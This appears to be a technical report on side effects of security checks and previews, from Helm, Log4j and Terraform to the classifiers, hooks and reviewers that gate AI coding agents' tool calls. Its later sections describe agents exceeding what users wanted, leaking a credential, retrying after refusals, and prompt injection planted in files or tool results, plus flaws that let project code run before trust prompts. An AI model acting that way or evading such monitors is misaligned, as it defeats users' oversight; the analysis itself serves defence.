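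Systems that validate addresses can still be vulnerable. IBM disclosed a flaw of this kind in ContextForge MCP Gateway, which relays requests between agents and the services they use. When the gateway called another agent, it validated the numeric address but did not force the connection to use it, although it did so for all its other outgoing requests. The address could therefore change between the check and the connection, as in LangChain's token counting, but here a logged-in user with few privileges could reach internal systems and read the full response. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-77822* (2026), a public record from September, lists a severity score of 8.2.

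### What signatures, allow lists and idempotent handlers solve

The sender signs a webhook message by using a secret key to compute a code from the content. The receiver can then verify that the message came from someone with the key and that nobody has altered it. If the signed content includes the time and a unique identifier, the receiver can also reject old messages and repeats.

Authenticating the caller would have helped with ingress-nginx, whose admission webhook accepted requests from anything on the pod network. Kubernetes lets administrators set up certificates or tokens for this, but the sample webhook server in its documentation does not authenticate callers by default. But a signature does not show that a message is going to a suitable address, so a correctly signed notification to an internal server is still SSRF. A signed verdict proves who gave it, but not what the signer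 did beforehand.

An allow list restricts where requests can go, but it is a poor fit for LangChain and for public services whose users register their own webhooks. It also doesn't control what an approved receiver does with the information. For example, if a Kubernetes administrator approves a webhook run by an outside company, that company receives the objects and user names in each request and may keep them.

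Idempotent handlers can process the same message more than once without repeating its effects. A2A recommends that servers retry failed deliveries, so a notification may arrive twice, and it advises receivers to handle duplicates this way. In the GPU example, an idempotent webhook would reserve two GPUs for a pod once, however many times Kubernetes called it. It would have to recognise the pod by something like its name and namespace, because the identifier in each Kubernetes request identifies the call, not the pod. The reservation would remain after a refusal, so the webhook would also need reconciliation.

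## Template expansion and dry runs in infrastructure tools

Kubernetes rejects a dry run if it would call a webhook that may have side effects. Other infrastructure tools also let engineers preview a change, by showing the final text of a configuration file or by listing what would change. Most of these tools run code to produce the preview, and what that code can access varies a lot.

### How filling in a template becomes execution

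A large system needs many configuration files that differ only in details, such as a host name or a password. Engineers therefore write a *template* with placeholders and let a program fill them in, which is called *template expansion* or *rendering*. If the template contains only fixed text and placeholders, the program only copies text.

Many template languages also have functions that can put a value in capitals, supply a default or insert today's date. The program has to call these functions to produce the final text, so anyone who asks to see the text runs whatever functions the template's author chose.

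Helm is a package manager for Kubernetes. Its packages, called *charts*, contain templates and default values that users can override. According to Helm's *Template Functions and Pipelines*, Helm has over 60 template functions. Most only compute something, for example by sorting a list, but some return the current time or a random number, so a check that uses them isn't pure.

According to Helm's *function list*, templates cannot access the computer's file system. But they can query a running Kubernetes cluster with `lookup` and make a DNS lookup with `getHostByName`.

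### Helm's getHostByName

`getHostByName` takes a host name and returns its network address. Christian Huth's *Get rid of hard-coded IPs in your Helm charts* describes an ordinary use for it. A Kubernetes network rule may need a numeric address, and the function saves the engineer from writing it into the chart by hand.

The host name can also contain other text, including the chart's values, which may be secrets. OSV's *CVE-2023-25165* (2023), a public vulnerability record, explains that a malicious chart could use the function to disclose values to an outside DNS server. The lookup happened when a user installed or upgraded a chart or ran `helm template`, and when another program used Helm's code to render a chart.

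The last case is the most relevant to checks, because `helm template` only displays the final text. Helm describes the command as rendering templates locally, with stand-ins for values that would normally come from the cluster. A cautious user might run it to inspect an unfamiliar chart before installing it. If they had already supplied real passwords, the inspection itself could disclose them.

OSV gives the flaw a severity score of 4.3 out of 10, or medium. The score reflects that an attacker needs some existing access and that the flaw exposes limited data. That seems about right for a chart that someone later installs, since its author can run software in the cluster anyway. If someone renders a chart and then rejects it, the DNS lookup may be the only harm the chart does.

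Philipp Stehle of SAP reported the flaw, and Helm's developers fixed it in version 3.11.1 in February 2023. According to the release notes, reproduced in Shivering Isles' *chore(deps): update dependency helm/helm to v3.11.1*, the function now returns an empty string unless the user passes `--enable-dns`. Programs that use Helm's code must turn on an equivalent setting to allow DNS lookups. Flux, a tool that installs Helm charts automatically, also keeps these lookups off by default because of "potential security implications".

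The developers called this a breaking change because charts that relied on the function stopped working properly. Without the option, Huth's template would produce the suffix "/32" with no address before it. Helm doesn't report an error at that point, so the user would presumably discover the problem only when Kubernetes rejected the rule.

`--enable-dns` applies to the whole command, so a user who turns it on for one legitimate lookup also permits any others in the chart. OSV recommends checking a chart's templates for `getHostByName` before using the chart, which is still good advice for anyone who needs the option. Searching the text for the function's name doesn't require rendering the templates.

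Other template systems have similar functions. Sprig is the general-purpose library that supplies most of Helm's functions, and its *Network Functions* page documents `getHostByName`. The *net functions* page for gomplate, another template tool, lists several DNS functions. A developer who adopts such a library to process text may also get network access.

### When a program treats data as a template

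The danger in Helm came from a malicious template. In two Java software flaws, the developers wrote the templates themselves, but the software also searched untrusted data for instructions and executed any it found.

Java programs use the Log4j library to write logs. Log messages often include text from outsiders, such as a user name. Log4j searched the whole message for placeholders and filled them in. In 2013, its developers accepted a contributed feature that let a placeholder fetch data through JNDI. MITRE's *Log4Shell and endemic vulnerabilities in open source libraries* (2022) describes JNDI as a Java feature for retrieving data and software instructions from remote sources.

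Goers (2021), in *CVE-2021-44228*, announced on December 10, 2021 that anyone who could control part of a log message could make the program load code from an outside server and run it. Guard code was as exposed as any other code that logged its input. A guard that correctly refused a malicious request and then logged it with Log4j could have run the attacker's code.

The first Log4j fix, version 2.15.0, turned off message lookups by default. It was incomplete in some configurations, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs*. Version 2.16.0 followed within days. It removed message lookups altogether and disabled JNDI by default, as The Register reported in *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021).

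The flaw, known as Log4Shell, affected thousands of software packages that included Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, reports that one federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted, although nobody had authoritative figures.

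The other flaw was in validators written for Java Bean Validation, a standard way to test whether incoming data follows a program's rules. A developer can write a custom rule with its own error message, which is a template that may contain small expressions for Java to evaluate. Developers often included the rejected value in the message so that users could see what was wrong. If the value contained an expression, Java evaluated that too. GitHub Security Lab's *Bean validation RCE* points out that this pattern could easily expose many applications, because developers normally validate untrusted data.

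One of those applications was the server for Corona-Warn-App, Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. When an infected user uploaded data, a validator checked the countries in it against a list of supported ones. According to GitHub Security Lab's *Securing the fight against COVID19 through OSS*, the validator put a country into the error message only if it was missing from the list. An outsider's code could therefore run only when the validator was about to reject the upload.

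The server ran this check before verifying the passcode that infected users received from a doctor or test centre, so an attacker did not need one. The researchers confirmed the flaw on their own copy of the server, where they could obtain database credentials, and did not try it on the live server.

They reported it to SAP, one of the companies that built the app, on October 21, 2020, and a fixed version was running six days later. The first fix left rejected values out of the error messages. The developers soon replaced it with a stronger one that turned off expression evaluation in messages, so a later programmer could not easily repeat the mistake. GitHub's *Insecure Bean Validation* lists another remedy that keeps the messages informative, in which the developer passes the rejected value as a separate parameter and the library inserts it as ordinary text.

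Alvaro Muñoz, one of the researchers, recalled in a GitHub retrospective (2023) that he had been studying how validators meant to keep out unsafe data "could actually be abused for the opposite purpose".

### Two ways to preview a database statement

The database PostgreSQL has two previews with similar names. `EXPLAIN` shows the steps the database would take to carry out a statement and uses stored statistics about the tables to estimate the work involved, without running the statement. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs it and adds the measured times and row counts. According to the PostgreSQL manual, reproduced in Crunchy Data's *EXPLAIN*, the database discards any rows that a query would return, but "other side effects of the statement will happen as usual", so previewing a deletion this way deletes the data.

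The measurements can be useful because the estimates are sometimes far off. In an example from Flavio Copes' *Queries and performance*, the database estimated that a search would return 500 rows, but it returned one after reading 100,000. Plain `EXPLAIN` would have shown only the estimate. The manual, in the copy at begriffs open source's *full-docs/html/sql-explain.html*, presents `ANALYZE` as a way to see whether the estimates "are close to reality".

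`EXPLAIN` is a *model-based* preview, which computes its answer from the proposed action and a description *ŝ* of the system's real state *s*. This kind of preview changes and sends nothing, but it can be wrong wherever *ŝ* differs from *s*. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` is an *execution-based* preview, which runs part of the real operation on *s* and observes the result. Its answer is usually more accurate, but an execution-based preview may leave a changed state *s*′ and send messages *m*.

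According to the PostgreSQL manual, users can cancel the changes `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` makes by running it inside a transaction and then rolling the transaction back, but they have to remember to do this. In *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, Johnston told PostgreSQL's developers that keeping the side effects was "an unfriendly default", since someone who manages databases only part of the time could reasonably expect a preview never to change anything.

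Rolling back doesn't cancel everything either. Copes warns that functions and changes to sequences, the counters that number new rows, can have effects that remain after a rollback.

### Terraform's plan

A model-based preview needs an up-to-date description of the system, and the tool usually has to contact the system to get one. Many previews therefore combine the two methods.

Engineers using HashiCorp's Terraform write a configuration that describes the servers, networks and other resources they want. `terraform plan` compares this configuration with what exists and lists the changes needed, and `terraform apply` makes them. The comparison is model-based, but a configuration often needs a fact from outside, such as the identifier of an existing network, and gets it from a *data source*.

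HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data* states that data sources fetch data but do not create or modify resources. According to HashiCorp's *Data Sources*, if Terraform already has all the information the query needs, it reads the data source before making the plan, so the plan can show the actual value. Otherwise, it reads the data source after making the plan.

Plugin developers write the code behind most Terraform data sources. HashiCorp tells them that data sources are "intended to have no side-effects". As with the `sideEffects` field in Kubernetes, the absence of side effects depends on whether developers comply.

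The `external` data source runs any program that the configuration names. According to Terraform's *External Data Source*, the program should have "no observable side-effects", and Terraform reruns it each time it refreshes its information. The program also receives all of Terraform's environment variables. Teams often put cloud credentials in these variables, so the program may be able to do whatever Terraform can.

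Suppose a company has a program that reserves the next free network address and prints it. An engineer mistakenly uses it as an external data source, which is easy to do because the program returns data. The first plan reserves an address. A reviewer asks for a correction, and the second plan reserves another. If the reviewer then rejects the change, two addresses stay reserved even though nobody applied anything.

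A hostile program could do much more, and it would run before anyone had approved the plan. Teams face this risk if they run a plan automatically for every pull request so that reviewers can see the effects. The same risk arises when an AI agent can edit the configuration and run `terraform plan` freely, needing a person's approval only for `terraform apply`. Read-only credentials would limit the damage, though the program could still disclose what it read.

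Users can't avoid this with Terraform's `-refresh=false` option, which covers only the resources that Terraform manages, according to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Why does `-refresh=false` not disable refresh of data sources?* An earlier version also skipped data sources and reused old results, but the developers considered this a bug. They chose accuracy, so planning still contacts external systems.

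The timing of side effects in Terraform data sources surprises people, and even well-meant ones are hard to rely on. In *Data external runs before resource proxmox_vm_qemu*, lethargosapatheia asked why an external program ran before Terraform had created the virtual machine it was meant to follow. The answer was that Terraform evaluates data sources as early as possible, unless the configuration declares that they depend on something else. In *Data source side effects*, a plugin developer wanted a data source to store login details in memory for use when Terraform later created a resource. The developer ran into unexpected behaviour, presumably because Terraform can read data and create resources at separate stages.

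### Pulumi and AWS CloudFormation

Pulumi does much the same job as Terraform, but its users describe their infrastructure in an ordinary programming language such as Python. `pulumi preview` has to run the user's program to find out which resources it defines. Pulumi doesn't create those resources during the preview, but it can't block the program's other side effects. If the code sends an email or writes directly to a database, it does so during the preview too. As with linters that run a project's settings file, the configuration is itself code.

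A program can check whether Pulumi is running a preview and skip some steps if it is. The preview is also incomplete in places. For example, a new server has no address until it is created, so code that needs the address generally cannot run during the preview.

Pulumi programs can also call functions from add-on packages. Pulumiverse (2026), a collection of such packages, documents a function that renders a Helm chart by running two command-line tools on the user's machine. A Pulumi preview that calls this function presumably also runs a Helm preview, so the user has to consider the side effects of both.

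AWS CloudFormation creates cloud resources from a template. Its preview, called a *change set*, lists the changes a template would cause. A template can call *macros*, which rewrite part or all of it, for example by adding standard settings. Each macro is a Lambda function, a piece of code that AWS runs on request.

CloudFormation has to run macros before it can list the changes, because the list depends on the final template. AWS's *Overview of CloudFormation macros* describes this order and strongly advises using change sets, since macros can add resources the user doesn't know about. AWS's *Create a CloudFormation macro definition* includes a sample error message for a failed macro that begins "Error creating change set", which confirms that macros run during the preview.

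The change set lists what the macros added to the template but not what their code did while running, which could include anything the Lambda function has permission to do. At a minimum, the function receives the template's content, and AWS's *template macros* states that the function's owner is billed each time a macro runs. The owner may not be the person who requested the preview.

### Ansible's check mode

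Ansible configures groups of machines by running a list of tasks called a *playbook*. According to Ansible's *Check Mode (“Dry Run”)*, Ansible "will not make any changes on remote systems" when run with the `--check` option. Each task uses a module, a unit of code for one kind of job. In check mode, modules that support it report what they would have changed, and the others do nothing.

A playbook's author can exempt a task from Ansible's dry run, called check mode. TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes* explains that Ansible normally skips shell commands in check mode, but that a task with the setting `check_mode: no` runs anyway and can change the machine. Check mode arrived in version 1.1, and Ansible's *playbooks checkmode*, an older edition of the documentation, describes an equivalent setting added in version 1.3.

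There can be a good reason to exempt a task from check mode. Suppose one task runs a command to find out which version of a program is installed, and the next upgrades the program if it is old. Check mode skips the command, so the second task has no version to check, and the preview may be wrong. Exempting the first task makes the preview accurate, and it is harmless because the command only reads.

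Ansible can't determine whether a command exempted from check mode only reads, so someone who runs `--check` on another person's playbook relies on that person's judgment. Whoever runs the check can find the exempted tasks beforehand by searching the playbook for the setting that exempts them.

### The previews compared

| Tool | What the preview really executes | What it can touch | Documented safeguard |
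|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, `helm template` | The chart's template functions | DNS servers or the Kubernetes cluster, if the user permits it | Both kinds of access are off by default |
| Terraform, `terraform plan` | Data sources, including external programs | The services that data sources query, and anything an external program can reach | HashiCorp expects data sources to have no side effects |
| Pulumi, `pulumi preview` | The user's program, without creating the resources it declares | Anything the program can reach | The program can detect a preview and skip steps |
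| AWS CloudFormation, change set | The Lambda functions behind the macros | Anything those functions have permission to use | AWS advises users to review the macros' output in the change set |
| Ansible, `--check` | Modules that support check mode, and any exempted tasks | The managed machines | Ansible skips unsupported modules unless the author exempts a task |
| PostgreSQL, `EXPLAIN` | The planning step only | Stored statistics, which it reads | The statement does not run |
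| PostgreSQL, `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` | The whole statement | The database, and anything the statement's functions can reach | The user can run it in a transaction and roll back |

The safeguards differ in who has to act. Helm's and Ansible's defaults protect users who do nothing, although Ansible lets a playbook's author override them. PostgreSQL's transaction protects only users who know they need it. Terraform and Pulumi leave protection to whoever wrote the code that runs. AWS's advice helps users catch an unwanted resource but does not limit the macro's actions.

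### What Helm's users pay for each kind of preview

Helm also lets users choose whether a dry run connects to the cluster. `--dry-run=client` avoids connecting, while `--dry-run=server` connects, runs the chart's `lookup` calls and has the server validate the result. Helm's documentation is not entirely consistent about whether an ordinary dry run contacts the cluster. *Template Functions and Pipelines* states that Helm is not supposed to contact the cluster's server in an ordinary dry run, but *Debugging Templates* says that an ordinary dry run of an installation also checks for conflicting resources already in the cluster.

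Without access to the cluster, `lookup` finds nothing, and a chart may act on that empty result. *Support Helm lookup Functionality for Server-Side Rendering of Existing K8s Resources*, by Sure Limpet, describes a chart that was supposed to create a configuration object only if none existed. The deployment service Harness rendered the chart without access to the cluster, so `lookup` never found the existing object. Rendering the chart had no side effects, but every deployment overwrote the object when Harness installed the output.

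Access to the cluster can create a security risk. The developers of helm-diff, a plugin that shows what a Helm upgrade would change, switched it to server-side dry runs to make the comparison more accurate. In 2023, before the next release, one of them warned in a GitHub commit message that this could open a security hole. Many teams run such tools in automated systems with access to the cluster, and anyone who could give one of these systems their own chart could use `lookup` to view the cluster's objects in the output. The developers made the server-side mode optional, so users who need accurate `lookup` results have to turn it on.

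## Checks around an AI agent's tool calls

Coding agents run many of the linters, package managers and preview commands described so far. The software around the agents adds its own checks when a user opens a project, when a user adds a tool, and before each tool call. Most of these checks have a hazard that already existed in ordinary software.

| Moment | How the software checks | Hazard it inherits |
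|---|---|---|
| Opening a project | It reads the project's settings and asks which developer tools are installed | Running the project's code, or sending requests that the project's settings control |
| Adding a tool | It starts an MCP server to read the descriptions of its tools | Running the server's code, and disclosing the descriptions to an outside scanner |
| Before a call: hook | It runs a command or sends the call to a web address | Anything the command does, or disclosure to whoever runs the address |
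| Before a call: validator | It contacts an address or runs generated code | SSRF, DNS disclosure or code execution |
| Before a call: link check, such as OpenAI's or Claude Code's | It looks up an address or host name in a list | Disclosure to whoever keeps the list |
| Before a call: model-based reviewer | It sends the call to a second model | Disclosure to the model's provider, and the effects of any tools the reviewer has |

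### Opening a project

A coding agent works inside a project folder and follows settings stored there. A stranger may have written the project, so Claude Code asks at startup whether the user trusts the folder. Until the user answers, nothing in the folder should be able to run code or determine where data goes.

Before version 1.0.39, Claude Code checked the version of the package manager Yarn before showing the trust prompt, and with some Yarn releases this check could run code from the project. Two advisories cover the fault, GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025), dated September 24, 2025, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), dated November 19. They differ mainly in which Yarn releases they cover. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59828* lists 2.0 and later, while a copy of the second record, *CVE-2025-65099*, lists 3.0 and later. Both give 1.0.39 as the first fixed version, so the November advisory does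 not mean that the first fix had failed.

GitLab scores the fault 9.8 out of 10, assuming that the victim doesn't have to do anything. That score seems too high, because the user had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. Tenable rates the fault high rather than critical.

Versions before 2.0.65 also sent authenticated requests using a project's own settings before the user agreed to trust the project. This could disclose the user's API key. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852*, dated January 21, 2026, rates this as medium severity (6.3). An assessment from the same day in MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* lists exploitation as "none".

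The Yarn fault resembles a linter loading a project's plugins. The January fault resembles SSRF because an outsider influenced where a trusted program sent its requests. Both faults occurred while Claude Code was still preparing to ask a question. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026), a summary of findings by the security company Check Point, notes that the risk now extends beyond running untrusted code to opening an untrusted project.

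A trust prompt can fail to protect the user if it is unclear, appears too late or is skipped. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reports that Claude Code asked "Do you trust the files in this folder?" without making clear that accepting let it execute those files without further confirmation. Anthropic reworded the warning. A month later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) described a bug in the trust dialog that let project code run before the user accepted. In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) recorded a flaw that could put a user in a permissive mode without showing the trust prompt. Anthropic has fixed all three problems.

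In August 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, began blocking the use of credentials in untrusted repositories, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a practitioner's notes on the release. This should limit the damage even when a startup step runs too early, because the step would have no key to disclose.

### Adding a tool

An agent chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a malicious MCP server can hide instructions in them. Scanners look for such instructions before the user lets an agent use the server. But a typical configuration file contains only the command that starts a local server, and the server supplies its tool descriptions once it is running.

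The security company Snyk makes a scanner called Agent Scan. Its documentation warns prominently that scanning a configuration "will execute the commands defined in them". An interactive scan goes as follows:

1. Agent Scan finds the configuration files of the agents installed on the machine.
2. For each local server, it shows the user the exact command and arguments, with the values of environment variables hidden, and asks for a yes or no.
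3. If the user agrees, it starts the server and retrieves the tool descriptions. If not, it records the refusal and never starts the server.
4. It analyses the descriptions locally and also sends them to Snyk, along with tool names and any *skills*, which are files of instructions that teach an agent a task.

Step 3 can run a stranger's code, and step 4 discloses data to a third party. Snyk says that it doesn't store the contents or results of tool calls, but a company's skills may describe confidential procedures.

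The consent prompt asks the user to approve the check before it runs, as RustRover's trust question does. It has the same weakness, because the user must decide before seeing the findings. The command on the screen may show only that a common interpreter will start some package, which reveals little about what the package does. Snyk therefore recommends running the scan in a container, virtual machine or other disposable environment when the configuration comes from someone else.

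Automated systems have nobody to answer the prompt, so Agent Scan requires them to pass `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers`, which starts every server without asking. Snyk advises using this option only after someone has verified all the commands. The tool's `inspect` command, which prints tool descriptions without analysing them, accepts the same option, so it presumably starts servers too.

Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents includes a scanner. *Tutorial 27 — MCP Scan CLI* states that "Live inspection has side effects". In live mode, the default, the scanner starts local servers and connects to remote ones. It requests only lists of what the servers offer and doesn't call their tools.

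The scanner also withholds most of the user's environment variables from the servers it starts. The same measure would have kept the service's keys away from CodeRabbit's linter, but Microsoft cautions that it is not a sandbox, because the server can still read files and use the network. By default, the scanner accepts only certain program names in the start command. This is also weak protection because the list doesn't cover the arguments, and an approved interpreter will run any code they contain.

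With the `--static-only` option, the scanner doesn't start or connect to anything. It examines the start command, the names of environment variables, the addresses of remote servers, and any tool descriptions written into the file. Microsoft recommends this mode for pull requests and other untrusted input, and uses it in its sample set-up for automated checks.

A static scan can't discover the tools of a running server. Configuration files typically contain no tool descriptions, so the scan misses the text where hidden instructions would appear. It is still the better first step for a stranger's file, because a suspicious command or address may be reason enough to reject it. Anyone who still wants the server can then run a live scan in a disposable environment.

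Even a live scan covers only the descriptions the server gives at the time, and the server can change them before the agent uses them. To detect changes, Microsoft's scanner can store a hash of each description and compare it on a later run. By default, that comparison starts the server again, which repeats the side effect.

### Hooks before each call

Claude Code's hooks let users insert their own checks before a tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists five types:

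- A *command hook* runs a program on the user's machine.
- An *HTTP hook* sends the call to a web address in a POST request and reads the verdict from the reply.
- An *MCP tool hook* calls a tool on one of the user's MCP servers.
- A *prompt hook* asks a Claude model for a verdict.
- An *agent hook*, which is experimental, starts a second agent that can read and search files before it decides.

A command hook can check a tool call with almost no side effects. The first example in Anthropic's reference searches the text of a shell command for a recursive deletion and denies the call if it finds one. Another example writes a line to a log file whenever the agent uses a memory server. Claude Code treats both hooks the same way, and none of the fields common to all hooks is like Kubernetes' `sideEffects`.

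Command hooks run with Claude Code's environment, so they can inherit credentials that they don't need. HTTP hooks can put an environment variable into a request header only if the user has listed it, and an administrator can limit the addresses these hooks may contact. But the request body contains the tool call, so if the agent has written a password into a command, the service behind the hook receives the password even if it then denies the call.

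An HTTP hook is a webhook with the usual weaknesses, including side effects that remain when it fails or replies too late. By default, it has up to ten minutes to reply, far longer than a Kubernetes webhook. If it fails, Claude Code goes ahead with the action by default, the opposite of Kubernetes' default. Since version 2.1.295, users can set Claude Code to block the action instead.

Hooks that match the same tool call run in parallel, so one hook can cause a side effect for a call that another hook blocks, just as the quota webhook reserved graphics processors for a rejected pod.

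Users can reduce unnecessary runs with a filter, for instance by running a hook only for Git commands. When Claude Code can't determine which commands a line of shell code contains, it runs the hook anyway. This is sensible for security, because a skipped check could let something harmful through, but it means a hook's side effects can still occur on commands the filter was meant to exclude.

A project's settings file can define hooks, so a repository's author can supply the guard code that runs before each call. This is legitimate and useful within a team, but it is one more reason the trust question has to come first. Companies can restrict Claude Code to hooks that their administrators have approved.

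### Validators in guard libraries

Developers who build their own agents can apply ready-made validators from a guard library to a model's output. Many of these only inspect text, for example by matching it against a pattern. But a validator that tests whether an address is reachable must contact it, with the consequences described for link checkers, and one that tests generated code by running it will execute whatever the model wrote. Both points follow from how these validators work rather than from a documented incident.

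A validator that tests whether an address is reachable, or tries out code by running it, may look safer than it is because the program applies it to the model's output, before any tool call exists. If the model copied an internal address from a web page, testing that address is server-side request forgery (SSRF). If the model copied code, the trial run executes it with the validator's privileges.

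*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guard that checks shell commands without executing them. Shell commands are hard to inspect because the shell assembles parts of them from variables and embedded commands just before execution. A guard could use a real shell to assemble these parts, but the shell might then run the embedded commands. AgentTrust instead rewrites the command as text and compares the results with 42 risk patterns and 170 rules. Yang argues that this makes the guard safe to use on untrusted input.

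AgentTrust agreed with the expected verdict in 95% of the 300 scenarios in its own benchmark, and in 96.7% of 630 others. Yang patched the rules before the second test and doesn't present it as a test on unseen data. Still, the results suggest that reading a command without running it can catch many problems.

Two parts of AgentTrust have side effects. One records earlier actions in a session to recognise a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps. This changes stored state, although Yang's definition lists the history among the check's inputs. The other, an optional component, sends ambiguous cases to a language model, so it discloses the action to whoever runs the model. If the model is unreachable, AgentTrust requests a review instead of allowing the action.

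### Model-based reviewers

Many agents now use language models as guards. Weng, Wang and colleagues studied 40 popular open-source agent systems in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) and found that 17 of them use a model's classification or score to decide which operations run next. In Gemini CLI, for example, a model's verdict can block a tool call.

A model reviewer that only reads text and replies with a verdict doesn't run the action's code or contact any address in it. It is still not a pure check, because it sends the proposed action to wherever the model runs. A model's behaviour also varies between runs, as Weng and colleagues point out, so the same inputs may get different verdicts.

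#### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with a model's. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and calls that match the user's own allow rules.
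2. It allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web fetches, to a classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the call, the same model reasons about the call before making a final decision.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, adding the second pass cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. The full classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That sample is small because such actions are rare and someone has to notice and label each one.

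In this design, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier's decisions, and removes tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. Anthropic doesn't mention the classifier having any tools. A separate probe on the server scans tool results for hostile instructions, but only after the tool has run.

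By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more information. Before a push or pull request, it now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. As Anthropic explains, the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives the state of the repository.

The announcement doesn't explain how Claude Code determines whether a destination is public. It may have to query the service that hosts the repository, which would then receive a request even if the classifier blocked the push. This would be a minor case of a common tradeoff, in which making a check more accurate adds a side effect.

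#### Codex's Auto-review

Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's reviewer judges an action only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

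The reviewer is a second Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It sees the agent's justification for the request but not its hidden reasoning. Cunningham's code-change note, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, describes the justification as part of the request. The Codex reviewer thus gets much of what Anthropic's classifier deliberately leaves out, including tool results that could explain why the agent wants to act.

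The reviewer can also look things up, using what OpenAI calls "read-only checks", which it says are rare. The commit note *Add guardian approval MVP* describes the original version, in which the reviewer ran in a read-only sandbox and ignored the user's and the project's command rules, which could otherwise have approved its commands automatically. But it inherited the network destinations that the session had already approved and could use them while reviewing. OpenAI may have changed this since.

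A read-only reviewer with network access can't alter local files, but it can still send a request. The risk is smaller in Codex's default set-up, because OpenAI keeps network access off in the local sandbox unless the user turns it on. A reviewer there would presumably inherit access to few network destinations, if any.

#### The two reviewers compared

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
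|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Calls that no allow rule or built-in exception covers | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it reads | User messages, tool calls and some facts about the repository | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls, tool results and the request |
| Whether it has tools | Anthropic describes none | Yes, for occasional read-only checks |
| Where the data goes | To the model that reviews it | To the model that reviews it; Codex also keeps transcripts on the user's machine by default |
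| When repeated refusals stop the agent | After three in a row or 20 in a session | After three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, counted within one turn |

The reviewing model probably receives little information that its operator didn't already have. The agent's own model has processed the same conversation, and the original Codex reviewer used the same model provider as the agent. In this respect, both reviewers are much less intrusive than an HTTP hook that sends each call to another company.

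Both companies let users exempt commands from review, but they differ on which ones. OpenAI recommends narrow exemptions, and its examples include `cargo test` and `pnpm run lint`. Anthropic suspends exemptions for package managers' run commands while auto mode is on, because those commands can run arbitrary code. Anthropic's position seems better founded. `cargo test` compiles the project first, so it runs the same build scripts as `cargo check`, and `pnpm run lint` runs whatever command the project has stored under the name "lint". However, Anthropic keeps exemptions for code formatters, some of which load plugins from the project.

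### What agents add to the problem

Most of these hazards predate AI agents, but three things change when a model writes the tool calls. Although the conditions for each change are documented, the consequences for a check's side effects are mostly inference.

*Untrusted text may influence what the agent writes as the check's input.* Anthropic lists instructions planted in files, web pages and tool results among the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Weng and colleagues traced chains of up to 12 steps in which one model's output becomes another's input, and concluded that an instruction planted early can affect decisions several calls later.

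An outsider can presumably influence a check even if the check blocks the action. For example, a checker might contact an emailed link before refusing it. The closest documented case is in PromptArmor's report on link previews, but a preview is not an approval check.

An agent can expose a credential without an outsider's involvement. In one case in Anthropic's internal log, an agent mistakenly uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster. If an agent put such a token into a command, an HTTP hook would send the token on when checking whether to allow the command.

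*Checks run many times with nobody watching.* An unfiltered hook runs before almost every tool call, including calls by subagents. In the systems that Weng and colleagues studied, 48% of model outputs influenced which operations ran or were themselves executed, and 73% of those outputs never reached a person. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

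A user may not notice much either. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have cared less than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. But the testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like fatigue.

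This suggests that small side effects add up. A developer who checks a link by hand sends one request and may notice an odd address. A guard that checks links for an agent working overnight could send thousands of requests, and the only trace may be in a log that nobody reads. Errors also accumulate if the guard writes a record or reserves something with each check.

*An agent may try again after a call is refused.* Both companies document this as intended behavior. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. Codex does much the same. Each system limits repeated refusals, since an agent could otherwise retry indefinitely. A Claude Code hook can also respond to a refusal with a message that the model may try again.

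In Codex, the user can select a refused action and approve it for one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again.

Each retry presumably repeats the check's side effects. If an agent tries three different links in a row and a link-checking hook refuses each one, the hook has still sent requests to three servers, although the agent opened nothing. The documented limits might not stop this soon, because Anthropic describes them as counting the classifier's refusals, not a hook's.

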